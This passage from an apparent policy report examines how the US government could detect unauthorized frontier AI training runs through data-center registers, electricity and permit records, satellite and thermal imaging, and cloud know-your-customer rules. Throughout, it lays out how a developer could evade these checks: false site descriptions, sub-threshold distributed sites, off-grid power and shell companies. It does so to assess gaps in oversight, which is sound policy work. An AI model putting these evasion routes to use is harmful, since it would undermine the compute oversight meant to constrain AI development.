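Since the order was revoked, most interest in listing data centers has come from people worried about electricity bills, the power grid and the environment. Their proposals would cover far more sites than Commerce's rule but require much less information about computing.

The widest is a survey by the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal government's energy statistics agency. On November 27, 2026, the EIA proposed an annual form for every US data center whose computing equipment has a design capacity of at least 1 MW. It expects about 1,400 filers, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The form would take an average of 8.7 hours to complete. A facility can be a separate building or a clearly delimited area within one, as 商傳媒 (2026), a Taiwanese outlet, reports in *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管*.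 The survey would also cover campuses whose buildings share power and cooling.

EIA hasn't published the questions yet, but its pilot surveys give some idea of them. In March EIA (2026) identified 196 companies running data centers in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, and asked them about energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics and servers. Those pilots were voluntary, but in April the agency told two senators that it planned to develop a mandatory survey, according to *Energy Information Administration announces plans for a mandatory data center survey* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. It is unclear from the November notice whether companies will have to answer. The public can comment until January 26, 2027, and EIA intends to run the survey later that year to collect data for 2026.

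An inspector looking for unauthorized training would see little of this information. EIA would publish only aggregate figures, under a 2018 law on confidential statistics that also bars agencies from using individual answers for enforcement. Investigators could not consult the government's list of 1,400 data centers unless Congress changed the law.

Two bills in Congress would make site-level information public. Representative Eugene Vindman, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Data Center Oversight Act in late October 2026. It would require EIA to publish information on existing and proposed data centers, including their owners and their energy and water use (Edwards, 2026, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power*). Operators would also have to disclose any nondisclosure agreements between facility owners and public officials. Ownership and planned sites are the most useful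 items for detecting unauthorized training. A government that knows about a site before construction has a year or more to ask what it is for.

The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, which Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced in June, is the only one of these proposals specific to AI. It would cover facilities, or connected groups of them, that have a peak load or rated capacity above 50 MW and house equipment for AI training, inference or deployment. Operators would report each year to the Environmental Protection Agency, which would publish the reports except for confidential business information, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Because the bill covers both training and inference, the list would show that a site does AI work but not which kind. The bill may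 get more attention from January, when Democrats take control of the House.

Other reports come from electricity suppliers, who have less reason to hide a customer's data center than the customer does. On December 3, 2026, Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). The law is mainly about permits for energy projects. It will also require utilities to report separately the electricity they sell to data centers, according to a senator's fact sheet that Edwards cites in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (2026). A utility's total for all its data centers would not identify any one of them, but EIA could compare it with the operators' own reports.

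PJM, a grid operator with large customers in 13 states, went further in July by proposing a mandatory register of large electricity users (Aton, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*, 2026). On October 9, federal energy regulators rejected most of PJM's wider plan for such customers (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, 2026). However, they approved a requirement that utilities report customers of 50 MW or more to the register, according to 商傳媒. The register is probably the closest thing the country now has to a list of its largest data centers, although it covers only one region and exists to manage power shortages.

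| Register | Status in early December 2026 | Who files | What it would show about training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce rule | Proposed in 2024, never final | Developers and cluster owners | Planned and completed runs above 10^26 operations |
| EIA survey | Proposed | Data centers of 1 MW or more | Probably nothing beyond energy use and some server data |
| Vindman bill | Introduced | Data center operators | Nothing directly, but it names owners and planned sites |
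| Beyer and Barragán bill | Introduced | AI sites above 50 MW | That the site does AI work of some kind |
| PJM register | Approved | Utilities, for customers of 50 MW or more | Nothing |

### Which secret sites would have to register?

The thresholds matter most in case A, the secret new site. The next table applies them to the runs calculated earlier, assuming H100s at 40% utilization. The 50 MW column covers both the Beyer and Barragán bill and PJM's register.

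| Run | H100s | Whole site at peak | Above Commerce's cluster threshold? | Above 50 MW? | Above EIA's 1 MW? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | 32,000 | 55 MW | No | Barely | Yes |
| 10^26 FLOP in 180 days | 16,000 | 27 MW | No | No | Yes |
| 10^26 FLOP in 365 days | 7,900 | 13 MW | No | No | Yes |
| 10^27 FLOP in 90 days | 322,000 | 547 MW | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10^27 FLOP in 365 days | 79,000 | 135 MW | No | Yes | Yes |

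A threshold of 50 MW would be low enough to cover runs of 10^27 FLOP but too high for runs of 10^26 FLOP. On recent Nvidia chips, even a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need a site of only a little over 30 MW. EIA's threshold is well below the power needed in every row of the table, since one megawatt of computing equipment supports about 700 H100s, which would take 11 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. If the legal limit were 10^24 FLOP, however, a 90-day run would need only 0.45 MW, and even EIA's survey would miss the site.

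### Can the government trust what operators report?

A company that has decided to train a forbidden model in a secret data center will not register the site, even if the law requires it. But a mandatory register can make the site suspicious once someone finds it, for example through electricity records or satellite images, when it would otherwise look like any other data center. Its owner will already have broken the law by not filing, so inspectors will have a reason to visit before they know anything about its chips.

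An unregistered site is more suspicious when few innocent owners fail to file. If 1,400 lawful sites had to register and there were one secret site, 98% compliance among the lawful owners would leave 28 lawful sites off the register along with the secret one. An inspector who found every missing site would then have 29 to visit, compared with 141 if only 90% complied. Many of these sites would be too small to matter, which would shorten the list in both cases. Still, a short form that nearly everyone files seems better for finding secret sites than a long one that many owners neglect.

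Penalties would raise compliance among ordinary owners, but they vary widely and some are weak. Under Commerce's rule, the maximum was a $10,000 fine or a year in prison, according to Mayer Brown. A training run of 10^26 FLOP costs roughly $140 million, about 14,000 times the fine, so only the prison term could have deterred anyone. Beyer and Barragán's bill sets no amount for its fines, and the Environmental Protection Agency could not fine an operator until a report was six months overdue, by which time a 90-day run would be over.

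Vindman's bill is much tougher, with fines of up to $1 million a day for missing, incomplete or misleading reports. Over a 90-day run, the fines could reach $90 million, about two thirds of the cost of the smaller run but only 6% of the cost of a 10^27 FLOP run. A company would also discount the fine by its chance of not being caught.

A company planning unauthorized training would do better to register its new site under a false description than to leave it off the register. It could call the site an ordinary cloud data center, which would explain the building, the power lines and the cooling equipment to anyone who noticed them. The company would then have to hide only what it used the site for.

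Outside checks can catch some of these lies. Suppose a site reports 45 MW of computing equipment, but a chip registry lists only 5,000 H100s there. Those chips and the equipment around them would draw about 7 MW. The other 38 MW might be for ordinary servers or future growth, but it could also power 27,000 unregistered H100s. An inspector could find out in an afternoon by walking through the building, if the law allowed the visit. Neither Commerce's proposed rule nor EIA's survey plan includes routine inspections.

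In case B, where a developer misuses its own known site, even a truthful register would help very little. Colossus 2 would appear on any list with a reasonable threshold. Its entry would give the owner, the capacity and perhaps a year's electricity use, but these might not reveal that the company had trained a forbidden model there. A run of 10^26 FLOP would use too little of the site's chip time to stand out in the yearly electricity total.

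A register of owners could even mislead in case C, where the developer rents. The entry for the New Carlisle campus, for example, would name Amazon but not its tenant, Anthropic. The Commerce rule would have handled this better than the energy proposals, because it required whoever conducted a run to report it, whether or not they owned the chips. Under a monopoly, however, a tenant running a forbidden job would not report it. A register could instead require owners to name every tenant with more than, say, 5,000 H100-equivalents and to update the entry within days of a change. The government would then know whom to ask about a rented cluster, but a developer could still rent through another company or split its run among smaller contracts.

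A register with a low threshold and heavy fines would make secret sites riskier, so a developer planning an unauthorized training run would probably use registered buildings instead. It already has, or can rent, registered buildings with enough chips for the run.

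## Could electricity records and satellite images expose an unregistered data center?

An unregistered data center still needs electricity and has to get rid of heat. Nearly all the electricity that chips draw turns into heat, so a site doing a 10^26 FLOP training run over 90 days on H100s gives off more than 40 MW of heat day and night. Researchers outside government already find data centers using permits and commercial satellite images, and the government could also use nonpublic utility records. This kind of search is mainly useful in case A, the secret new site.

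### Traces that appear before training begins

Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. For the largest ones, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt. Most of the traces appear during this period, while the government could still prevent the training run.

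| Trace | When it usually appears | Who could see it | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a grid connection | Often years before operation | Utility | A factory, or a project that nobody ends up building |
| Order for large transformers | Often a year or more before | Manufacturer | Any large electricity user |
| Air permit for generators or turbines | Before installation | State regulator | A hospital, a factory, a lawful data center |
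| Land clearing, foundations, steel frame | Months to years before | Anyone with satellite images | A warehouse |
| Cooling units and substation | Late in construction | Anyone with satellite images | A lawful data center, some factories |
| High electricity use | From the first tests | Utility | A bitcoin mine, a smelter |
| Heat | Once the equipment runs | Anyone with thermal images | Any of the above |

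Air permits have been especially useful for finding data centers. Nearly all data centers have backup diesel generators, which often need a state permit because they pollute. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, found more than 500 planned US data centers by searching hundreds of these permit files, along with investor filings and local news. The work took three people most of a summer, according to Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*. One Texas file contained 312 pages on OpenAI's Stargate project under the name Longhorn Data Center, and Meta had used a holding company called Wildcat LLC. Business Insider (2026) requested generator permits from all 50 states and Washington, DC, to map data centers and estimate their power use.

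Those companies hid their names but not their buildings. A company planning an unauthorized run might avoid the permit by going without backup generators. A training run can restart from a saved copy after a power cut, so it needs them less than a bank's servers do. Epoch AI already finds that backup capacity at the largest AI sites is increasingly far below their peak power.

Faster construction is also shortening the warning time. Meta's first five buildings in New Albany, Ohio, each took two to three years to build. Meta then put up large tents for its chips instead, which roughly halved the construction time, according to Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase*.

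### Estimating chips from cooling equipment

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the institute finds data centers and estimates how many chips they hold. The researchers usually start with news, company statements, social media or other databases. For example, after the New York Times reported Amazon data centers in Mississippi, they scanned satellite images of Madison County for freshly cleared land, found some likely buildings and matched them to a known Amazon site in Indiana. They also found Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio while looking for a Meta site.

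To tell a data center from a warehouse, the researchers look for three things together: cooling equipment on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators, and a substation. They then buy sharper images, ideally with pixels of 30 cm or less, and count the cooling units and the fans on each. A statistical model, which they fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans and its floor area into cooling capacity. Two more formulas give the power:

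computing power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

site power = computing power × peak overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from sources other than the computers, such as lighting. The peak overhead is 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others.

Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, at a Google data center in Omaha and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document gave almost exactly the same figure. With an assumed cooling overhead of 1.1, that capacity would support about 191 MW of computing equipment and a site of 230 MW. If the site held only H100s, at 1.4 kW each, it would have about 137,000. Epoch AI usually doesn't know the chip type and infers it from which chips the owner was buying shortly before the site opened.

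In theory, the cooling estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Where other figures were available, Epoch AI's estimates were 77% to 118% of them, but it had tuned the model on the same data, so the error at a new site may be larger. It also expects 80% of its estimates of computing power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and first calculated 1.5 GW, an unrealistic figure for a building that size.

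An estimate with a factor of 1.4 error can show that a newly found building could hold a frontier run, but it is much too imprecise for checking a site the government already knows about. In the Omaha example, the estimate would range from 98,000 to 191,000 chips, so a difference of 32,000 chips, enough for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP, would be too small to detect.

### How much would a search from above miss?

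In November 2025, Epoch AI's list included 13 US sites, which held about 15% of the AI computing capacity that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated the list's coverage at 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

The 46% is not a detection rate, because Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so much of the missing capacity is capacity it never looked for. The figure may also overstate how easily unregistered sites could be found, since the owners of many listed sites had announced them. Epoch AI acknowledges that some data centers will be too obscure to find, and that sites below 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing. Amazon's standard data center building can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans outside.

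The Federation of American Scientists studied satellite images of two data centers, one in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis. In Ajman, fenced construction yards were visible in May 2024, five months before the owner announced the project. In April 2025 the owner said the steel structures were complete, but an image from that month showed unfinished foundations. Images can therefore expose a false statement about a known site. The study's author, a trained imagery analyst who had also worked on Epoch AI's project, thinks satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because the buildings may look too generic. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) also used images only to check known sites. It took addresses from vendors' records and then confirmed that a plausible building stood at each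 one.

A government could afford to search the whole country. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometer, so one pass over the 48 contiguous states would cost around $120 million at that price, less than the cheaper of the two training runs. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels 10 meters wide, which is sharp enough to show land clearing, but a 10 MW data center may cover only 2,000 square meters, or 20 pixels.

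Telling data centers apart from other buildings is the harder part. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports on an image classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer built to do this. It caught every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10 MW figure rests on this single analysis. The false-alarm rate matters just as much, because the United States has roughly six million commercial buildings, and a classifier that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce 6,000 false alarms. Checking the flagged buildings against utility records would shorten the list considerably, since few of them would draw tens of megawatts.

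### Heat shows that a site is running

Ordinary satellite images show what a company has built but not whether it is switched on. Thermal images can show that. In December 2025, the British company SatVu released a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 meters (SatVu, 2025). Warm chillers and transformers showed which parts of the site were active, and the rest looked dormant. SatVu didn't name the mine, but *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Rockdale has Riot Platforms' 700 MW facility, which it calls the largest in the country.

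SatVu sells such images, but its announcement gives no error rates. The company had no working satellite when it made the announcement. HotSat-1 took the picture before its camera failed, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*. Its replacement went into orbit on March 30, 2026.

If Riot replaced its mining machines with AI chips of the same total power, the site would look much the same in a thermal image. Thermal images can't show what the machines are computing, and telling training from other work would require much more frequent power readings from inside the site. An inspector could still use thermal images to test a claim that a building is empty or unfinished. In March 2026, an analytics firm checked a 50 MW building in Vineland by drone and satellite and found it idle, although its reported startup date was October 2025, according to SynMax's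 *From land clearing to thermal signatures*.

### Electricity that never passes through a utility's meter

Some data centers now generate their own power, usually from natural gas. Business Insider found that, by the end of 2025, states had issued at least 20 permits for power plants meant to serve data centers. A utility's records would show little or none of the power such a plant supplied.

On-site generation leaves other traces, however. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Memphis site, Colossus, but photographs from a plane in April 2025 showed 35. In Vineland, New Jersey, reporters with a thermal drone filmed an AI data center running on more than 60 unpermitted gas generators, each the size of a tractor-trailer, according to Floodlight's *One of East Coast's largest data centers accused of 'violating federal law'*. In both cases, people chose the site because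 they already knew about it, so these cases are weak evidence about the chance of finding generators at a site that nobody is watching.

A gas plant also makes a site hotter. If its turbines are 35% efficient, a data center drawing 42 MW on average has to burn about 120 MW worth of gas. All of that energy ends up as heat at the site, nearly three times what the same data center would give off on grid power. The gas most likely comes from a pipeline company that meters it.

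State permit files can miss some of a data center's power supply. For Colossus 2, xAI put gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A search of only Tennessee's files would have missed them. Scher and Thiergart raise the possibility that small reactors like those on aircraft carriers could secretly supply up to a few hundred megawatts. A foreign government might manage that, but it is hard to imagine an American company doing so.

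### Bitcoin mines, factories and old buildings

Utilities see a data center as a customer with high demand that barely changes between day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten list many other customers that fit this description, including smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants. Bitcoin mines are the closest match. EIA has identified 137 of them in the United States, with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW. That is an average of 75 MW each, more than the 55 MW that the 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need.

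The government has had trouble even counting cryptocurrency miners. The US Energy Information Administration started an emergency survey of them in 2024 but halted it after two companies sued, calling the survey rushed and invasive, according to Reuters reporter Laila Kearney.

Reusing an old building removes some of the early traces. xAI put Colossus in a former appliance factory, so there was no land clearing or steel frame to notice. But the existing substation next door could supply only 8 MW. The local utility had to deliver another 142 MW through a new substation, and a third one of about the same size followed. The turbines, cooling towers and rows of chillers were easy to see from above. The disguise would work better at a factory that already had a large grid connection. A former smelter might well be able to draw 55 MW without asking its utility for anything, and the utility's records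 would show only that a customer had started using a lot of electricity again.

### Earlier searches for suspicious electricity use

American police have already used electricity records to look for hidden indoor activity. For about a decade, the public utility in Sacramento, California, searched the records of its 650,000 customers at the request of police looking for illegal cannabis farms. It passed on more than 33,000 tips about households with supposedly high usage, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that represented the plaintiffs who sued over the searches. A state court has since ended the program.

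The program lowered its threshold for suspicion from 7,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023. One of the utility's own analysts admitted to using 3,500 in a month. Sheriff's deputies came to Alfonso Nguyen's home, accused him of growing cannabis and threatened to arrest him when he refused a search. He had never grown any. He used extra electricity because of a spinal injury, and charged an electric wheelchair at home. *Sacramento Uses Smart Electric Meters To Spy on Residents* (Tuccille, 2025), a critical opinion column, reports that searches often turned up fish tanks, medical devices or people mining cryptocurrency. It also cites a Sacramento Bee finding that 86% of the police's assessments between 2017 and 2019 targeted Asians, who made up 18% of residents.

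A search for frontier training would not need to look at homes. The run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days uses about 30 million kWh a month, more than 10,000 times Sacramento's final threshold. But if the government lowered its limit to 10^24 FLOP, a 90-day run at that limit would use only about 300,000 kWh a month, as many ordinary businesses do.

Electricity records can also miss a data center that steals its power. In May 2021, British police raided an industrial unit near Birmingham that they believed was a cannabis farm, partly because a drone had detected its heat. They found a bitcoin mine instead, according to Meyer (2021) in *British cops thought they were busting a pot farm*. The mine's roughly 100 computers ran on stolen power that bypassed the normal supply, according to The Independent's *Police looking for cannabis farm find illegal crypto 'mine' instead*. Billing records might not have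 revealed the site, even though its heat was detectable from the air.

Countries that hunt illegal cryptocurrency miners have found many of them but haven't eliminated the problem. Malaysia's national utility found 13,827 premises using power illegally for mining between 2020 and August 2025, according to the German broadcaster DW. Police there use thermal drones, handheld power sensors and complaints from neighbors, according to The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025). China banned mining in 2021, and its measured share of the world total fell to zero. By the end of October 2025 its share was back at 14%, according to LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*. Some miners had probably kept working after the ban, hidden behind foreign internet addresses, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin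 mining new data reveal a surprising resurgence*.

Mining is easier to hide than training, though. Mining machines work independently, so their owner can scatter them among shops and empty houses, whereas a frontier training run needs thousands of chips with fast links between them.

### At what size does a site stand out?

A site with 450 MW of computing equipment, enough for a run of 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, would be very hard to miss. Epoch AI lists only four US AI data centers above 473 MW. A few bitcoin mines and smelters use comparable amounts of electricity, but inspectors could still visit every such site in the country within weeks. The site would need at least 15 cooling towers like the ones in Omaha. It would also take up a lot of land. Epoch AI measured the Colossus site at 0.39 square kilometers and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 3.5.

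At 45 MW, the site would be one of hundreds of US electricity users that large. There seems to be no public count of them, but they include many of the 137 bitcoin mines and most of the AI data centers on Epoch AI's list, as well as ordinary data centers and heavy industry. Two cooling towers like those in Omaha would be enough to cool the site, and they would look more unusual on a smaller building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite federal figures that 43% of commercial buildings above roughly 200,000 square feet have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. If the site used air-cooled chillers of about 1 MW each instead, it would need around 50 of them, which would be easier to notice.

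Hundreds of candidates is still a manageable number. A dozen teams, each making two visits a week, could cover 500 sites in about five months. That is too slow to stop a 90-day run already under way, but the teams would have more time if they started while sites were under construction.

Grid safety rules may lead to a national list of such sites. In July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, to produce standards for large computing loads by December 31 and to develop rules for registering those loads (FERC, 2026). An April draft would have covered data centers and cryptocurrency mines that draw 20 MW or more through a connection of at least 60 kilovolts (NERC, *Large Loads Action Plan*, 2026). NERC posted revised criteria for comment in August (Henry and Quigley, *Texas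 RE Update*, 2026). A 20 MW threshold would cover the 55 MW site but not the 13 MW one that could finish the same run in a year.

Satellite images quickly become less useful for finding data centers below about 10 MW. A data center with the capacity of 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with the capacity of 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container. This gives a developer who wants to avoid detection a reason to split a training run across small sites. The seven sites of 5,000 H100s each that could share a run of 10^26 FLOP would each peak at 8.5 MW, below both the draft NERC threshold and the smallest site that Clymer's classifier reliably detected. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even a single site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out if the owner is actively hiding it, although 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

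*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also warns that training spread over many small clusters is becoming more practical and would weaken this kind of search. But it predicts that a very scattered network would need many accomplices, so interviews and whistleblowers could still expose it. A run of 10^27 FLOP in 90 days would take 65 sites, each with 5,000 H100s and its own building, power supply and technicians.

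## Could cloud providers identify customers who are training frontier models?

When a developer rents chips, the provider knows how many it uses, for how long, and who pays. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules would require compute providers to verify their customers' identities and report some customers to the government. The idea comes from banking. American banks must identify their customers, find out who really owns a corporate customer, and report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), an office of the Treasury. Compute providers don't have to do any of this for their American customers.

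### From threshold to refusal

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) worked out how the banking rules could apply to AI. One of their main concerns was that Chinese companies could rent chips they weren't allowed to buy, but their five-step scheme would cover American customers as well.

1. **Threshold.** The government sets an amount of computation, measured in total operations, above which the rules apply. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the size of GPT-4 or Claude 2 and reviewing the level regularly. Providers track each customer's running total, with warnings at levels such as 50% and 80%.
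2. **Identity check.** The customer supplies its proof of incorporation, tax number and list of directors. It also gives the name, birth date, nationality and home address of everyone who controls it or owns at least 25% of it. The provider checks these details against government registries, and asks what the computing is for and whether the customer will sublet any of it.
3. **Record.** The provider keeps a file on all the above-threshold computing it has granted or refused.
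4. **Report.** The provider tells the government about any customer that matches an official "high-risk" profile.
5. **Refusal.** The provider turns away customers that the rules exclude and cuts off any that reach the threshold without passing the checks. The government can also order it to pause or end a customer's service.

The scheme's main advantage over the methods described so far is the last step, because a provider can stop a run while it is under way. An inspector who finds an unregistered building still has to get inside before stopping one.

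The fourth step would need rewriting for a domestic monopoly. Most of Egan and Heim's warning signs involve foreign links, such as sanctions listings, directors affiliated with research institutions in a country of concern, or large data transfers to one. Only two would likely apply to an American developer: an unclear source of funding, and a request for far more computing than today's leading models typically need. Providers could instead report every large customer without a training permit, but if inference remained lawful without a permit, most of those customers would be innocent.

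### What a provider can learn from its own bills

Cloud companies charge by the chip-hour, which is one chip rented for one hour. They can convert a customer's bill into FLOP by rearranging the formula for the number of chips in a run. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 69 million H100-hours at 40% utilization. The bill does not record utilization, so a cautious provider might assume that every chip ran at its peak speed, which would lower the threshold to 28 million H100-hours.

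The provider also knows which chips the customer ordered and how the network connects them. Egan and Heim point out that an order worth tens of millions of dollars usually goes through a sales team well before the work begins. Tim Fist, then a fellow at the think tank CNAS, thinks billing data also reveal a lot. A customer with 20,000 H100s on a high-speed network is "probably not hosting a fashion blog", he wrote in Welch's *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (2024). That many chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about five months.

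A provider does not normally see its customer's code, data or model. Privacy terms in cloud contracts forbid it to look, and some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes looking technically impossible. A month of inference can produce the same bill as a month of training. Egan and Heim acknowledge that a customer's stated purpose is hard to verify, and hope that further research, such as work on network traffic, will help distinguish training from inference.

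A threshold of 69 million H100-hours on a customer's total computing would flag OpenAI and Anthropic several times a week without revealing anything about a particular run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s in December 2025, most of them rented. At that rate, it uses 69 million H100-hours every 40 hours, whatever the chips are doing. Anthropic would take about 58 hours. If the count never resets, the threshold would also eventually flag small customers that aren't training models. A company that rented 1,000 H100s just for inference would cross it after eight years. Counting over a single year would avoid this, because a customer would then have to average 7,900 H100s to cross the threshold.

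Egan and Heim expected most customers to be far below or far above the threshold. KYC adds little for OpenAI or Anthropic, which the government already knows about, but it is much more useful when an unknown company orders 32,000 H100s. Even then, the provider should check the customer when the customer signs the contract, because the two warnings would not come until days 45 and 72 of a 90-day run.

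### US rules look for foreign customers

In January 2009 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that supplying computing capacity through the cloud did not fall under its export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Data center operators could therefore rent chips to customers in countries to which shipping the same chips would have required a license.

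The first attempt to identify cloud customers targeted hackers. On January 19, 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules under which US cloud companies would verify their foreign customers. President Biden's 2023 AI order called for reports on foreign customers who train large models. Commerce combined the two in a proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It would have required cloud companies to run a customer identification program, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report any deal that could let a foreign person train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks.

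The deadlines were too long to stop a training run before it finished. Providers would have had 15 days to report, according to Fist, and up to 180 days to comply if Commerce ordered them to restrict a customer. Two consecutive 90-day runs could finish within those 180 days.

A version of AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* based on a March 2025 copy lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, and there is no sign that Commerce has finalized or withdrawn it since. The training reports lost their legal basis when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the identity checks rest on Trump's own 2021 order.

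The rule would have had little effect on American developers in any case. Once a provider had verified that a customer and all its owners were US persons, the provider would have had no further duties for that account. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for cloud, data center and web-hosting companies, quotes the relevant clause in its comments to Commerce.

A narrower rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It is meant to stop companies from getting around export controls by renting chips in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Exporters now need a license if they know that advanced chips will go to a data center that supplies "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau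 or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule's text, the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also covers data centers that take on such customers later. Data centers that already had such customers must obtain a license within 90 days, or by mid-February 2027. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online stores.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), either at one data center or across several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For the H100 at 8 bits, this gives

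1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

A total of 760 H100s is low compared with a frontier run. At 40% utilization, they would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP and would perform about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days.

The customer checks are about nationality. Data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, which includes checking whether persons in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control them. An American developer with American owners would pass, however many chips it rented. The license requirement also applies only to exports and transfers abroad, so a chip that one American company sells to another for use in the United States appears to be outside the rule.

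| Scheme | Status in early December 2026 | Whom providers would check | Trigger | Would it single out an American developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim | Proposal from 2023 | All large customers | Total operations, at first about the size of GPT-4 | Possibly, if the risk profile covered domestic customers |
| 2024 cloud rule | Proposed, apparently never final | Foreign customers | Any account, with extra reports for large models | No |
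| November 2026 rule | In force | Companies tied to China, Macau and embargoed countries | 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s | No |

The November rule is still a useful precedent. It requires data centers to find out who is behind a customer renting 760 chips. A domestic law that required the same for a customer renting 7,900 chips would extend to the US a check that the industry already has to do abroad.

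### Shell companies

An unauthorized developer would have good reason to rent under another name. Fist doubts that identity checks would stop a well-funded customer, because anyone who can pay for a frontier training run can also pay for false documents and shell companies. He was writing about foreign customers, but a domestic company would find the checks even easier to evade because it wouldn't have to hide its nationality.

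Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal relied partly on a new federal requirement to reduce this problem. From January 2024, companies registered in the United States were to report to FinCEN who ultimately owned or controlled them, which would have given providers an official record to support their checks. But FinCEN removed the requirement for US companies in March 2025, so the proposal lost one of its better safeguards for the customers that matter to a domestic monopoly. A provider dealing with an unfamiliar American company now depends largely on documents from the customer itself and on state incorporation records, which often do not name the owners.

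The size of a frontier run partly makes up for this. If companies rent out half of the assumed US stock of 10 million H100-equivalents, at most 156 customers could be renting 32,000 chips each at any one time. The government could investigate all of them, including where they got the roughly $140 million that a run of 10^26 FLOP costs. Egan and Heim recommend spot checks for the same reason. Investigators could start with newly formed companies that have that much money and no known products, although some honest AI startups also fit this description.

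A front company with a real business would be much harder to recognize. If an established software company rented the chips and let someone else train a model on them, every document it gave the provider could be genuine, and the identity check would not reveal the developer.

### Resellers and reluctant providers

Resale causes the same confusion even when everyone is honest. A company that owns chips may rent them to a smaller cloud company, which rents them to somebody else. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition explains that the owner often has no contact or payment details for the final customer, and that resellers guard their customer lists as a valuable asset. The 2024 rule would have dealt with this by counting American resellers as providers, so each company in the chain had to identify the next. This could work as long as every reseller is honest, but the companies above a dishonest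 one may have no way of noticing.

Providers may not want to look closely at their customers. The maximum civil fine under the 2024 rule was $250,000 per violation, according to the coalition. Rent for a 10^26 FLOP training run would be about 560 times that amount. The rule also allowed for criminal penalties, which would probably worry executives more.

Egan and Heim write that few banks complied with the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, when regulators did not enforce them. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. For compute providers, Egan and Heim suggest substantial fines for violations and rewards for employees who report them. They admit that a regulator might struggle to tell when a provider was failing to do its checks, since the provider would understand the technology far better.

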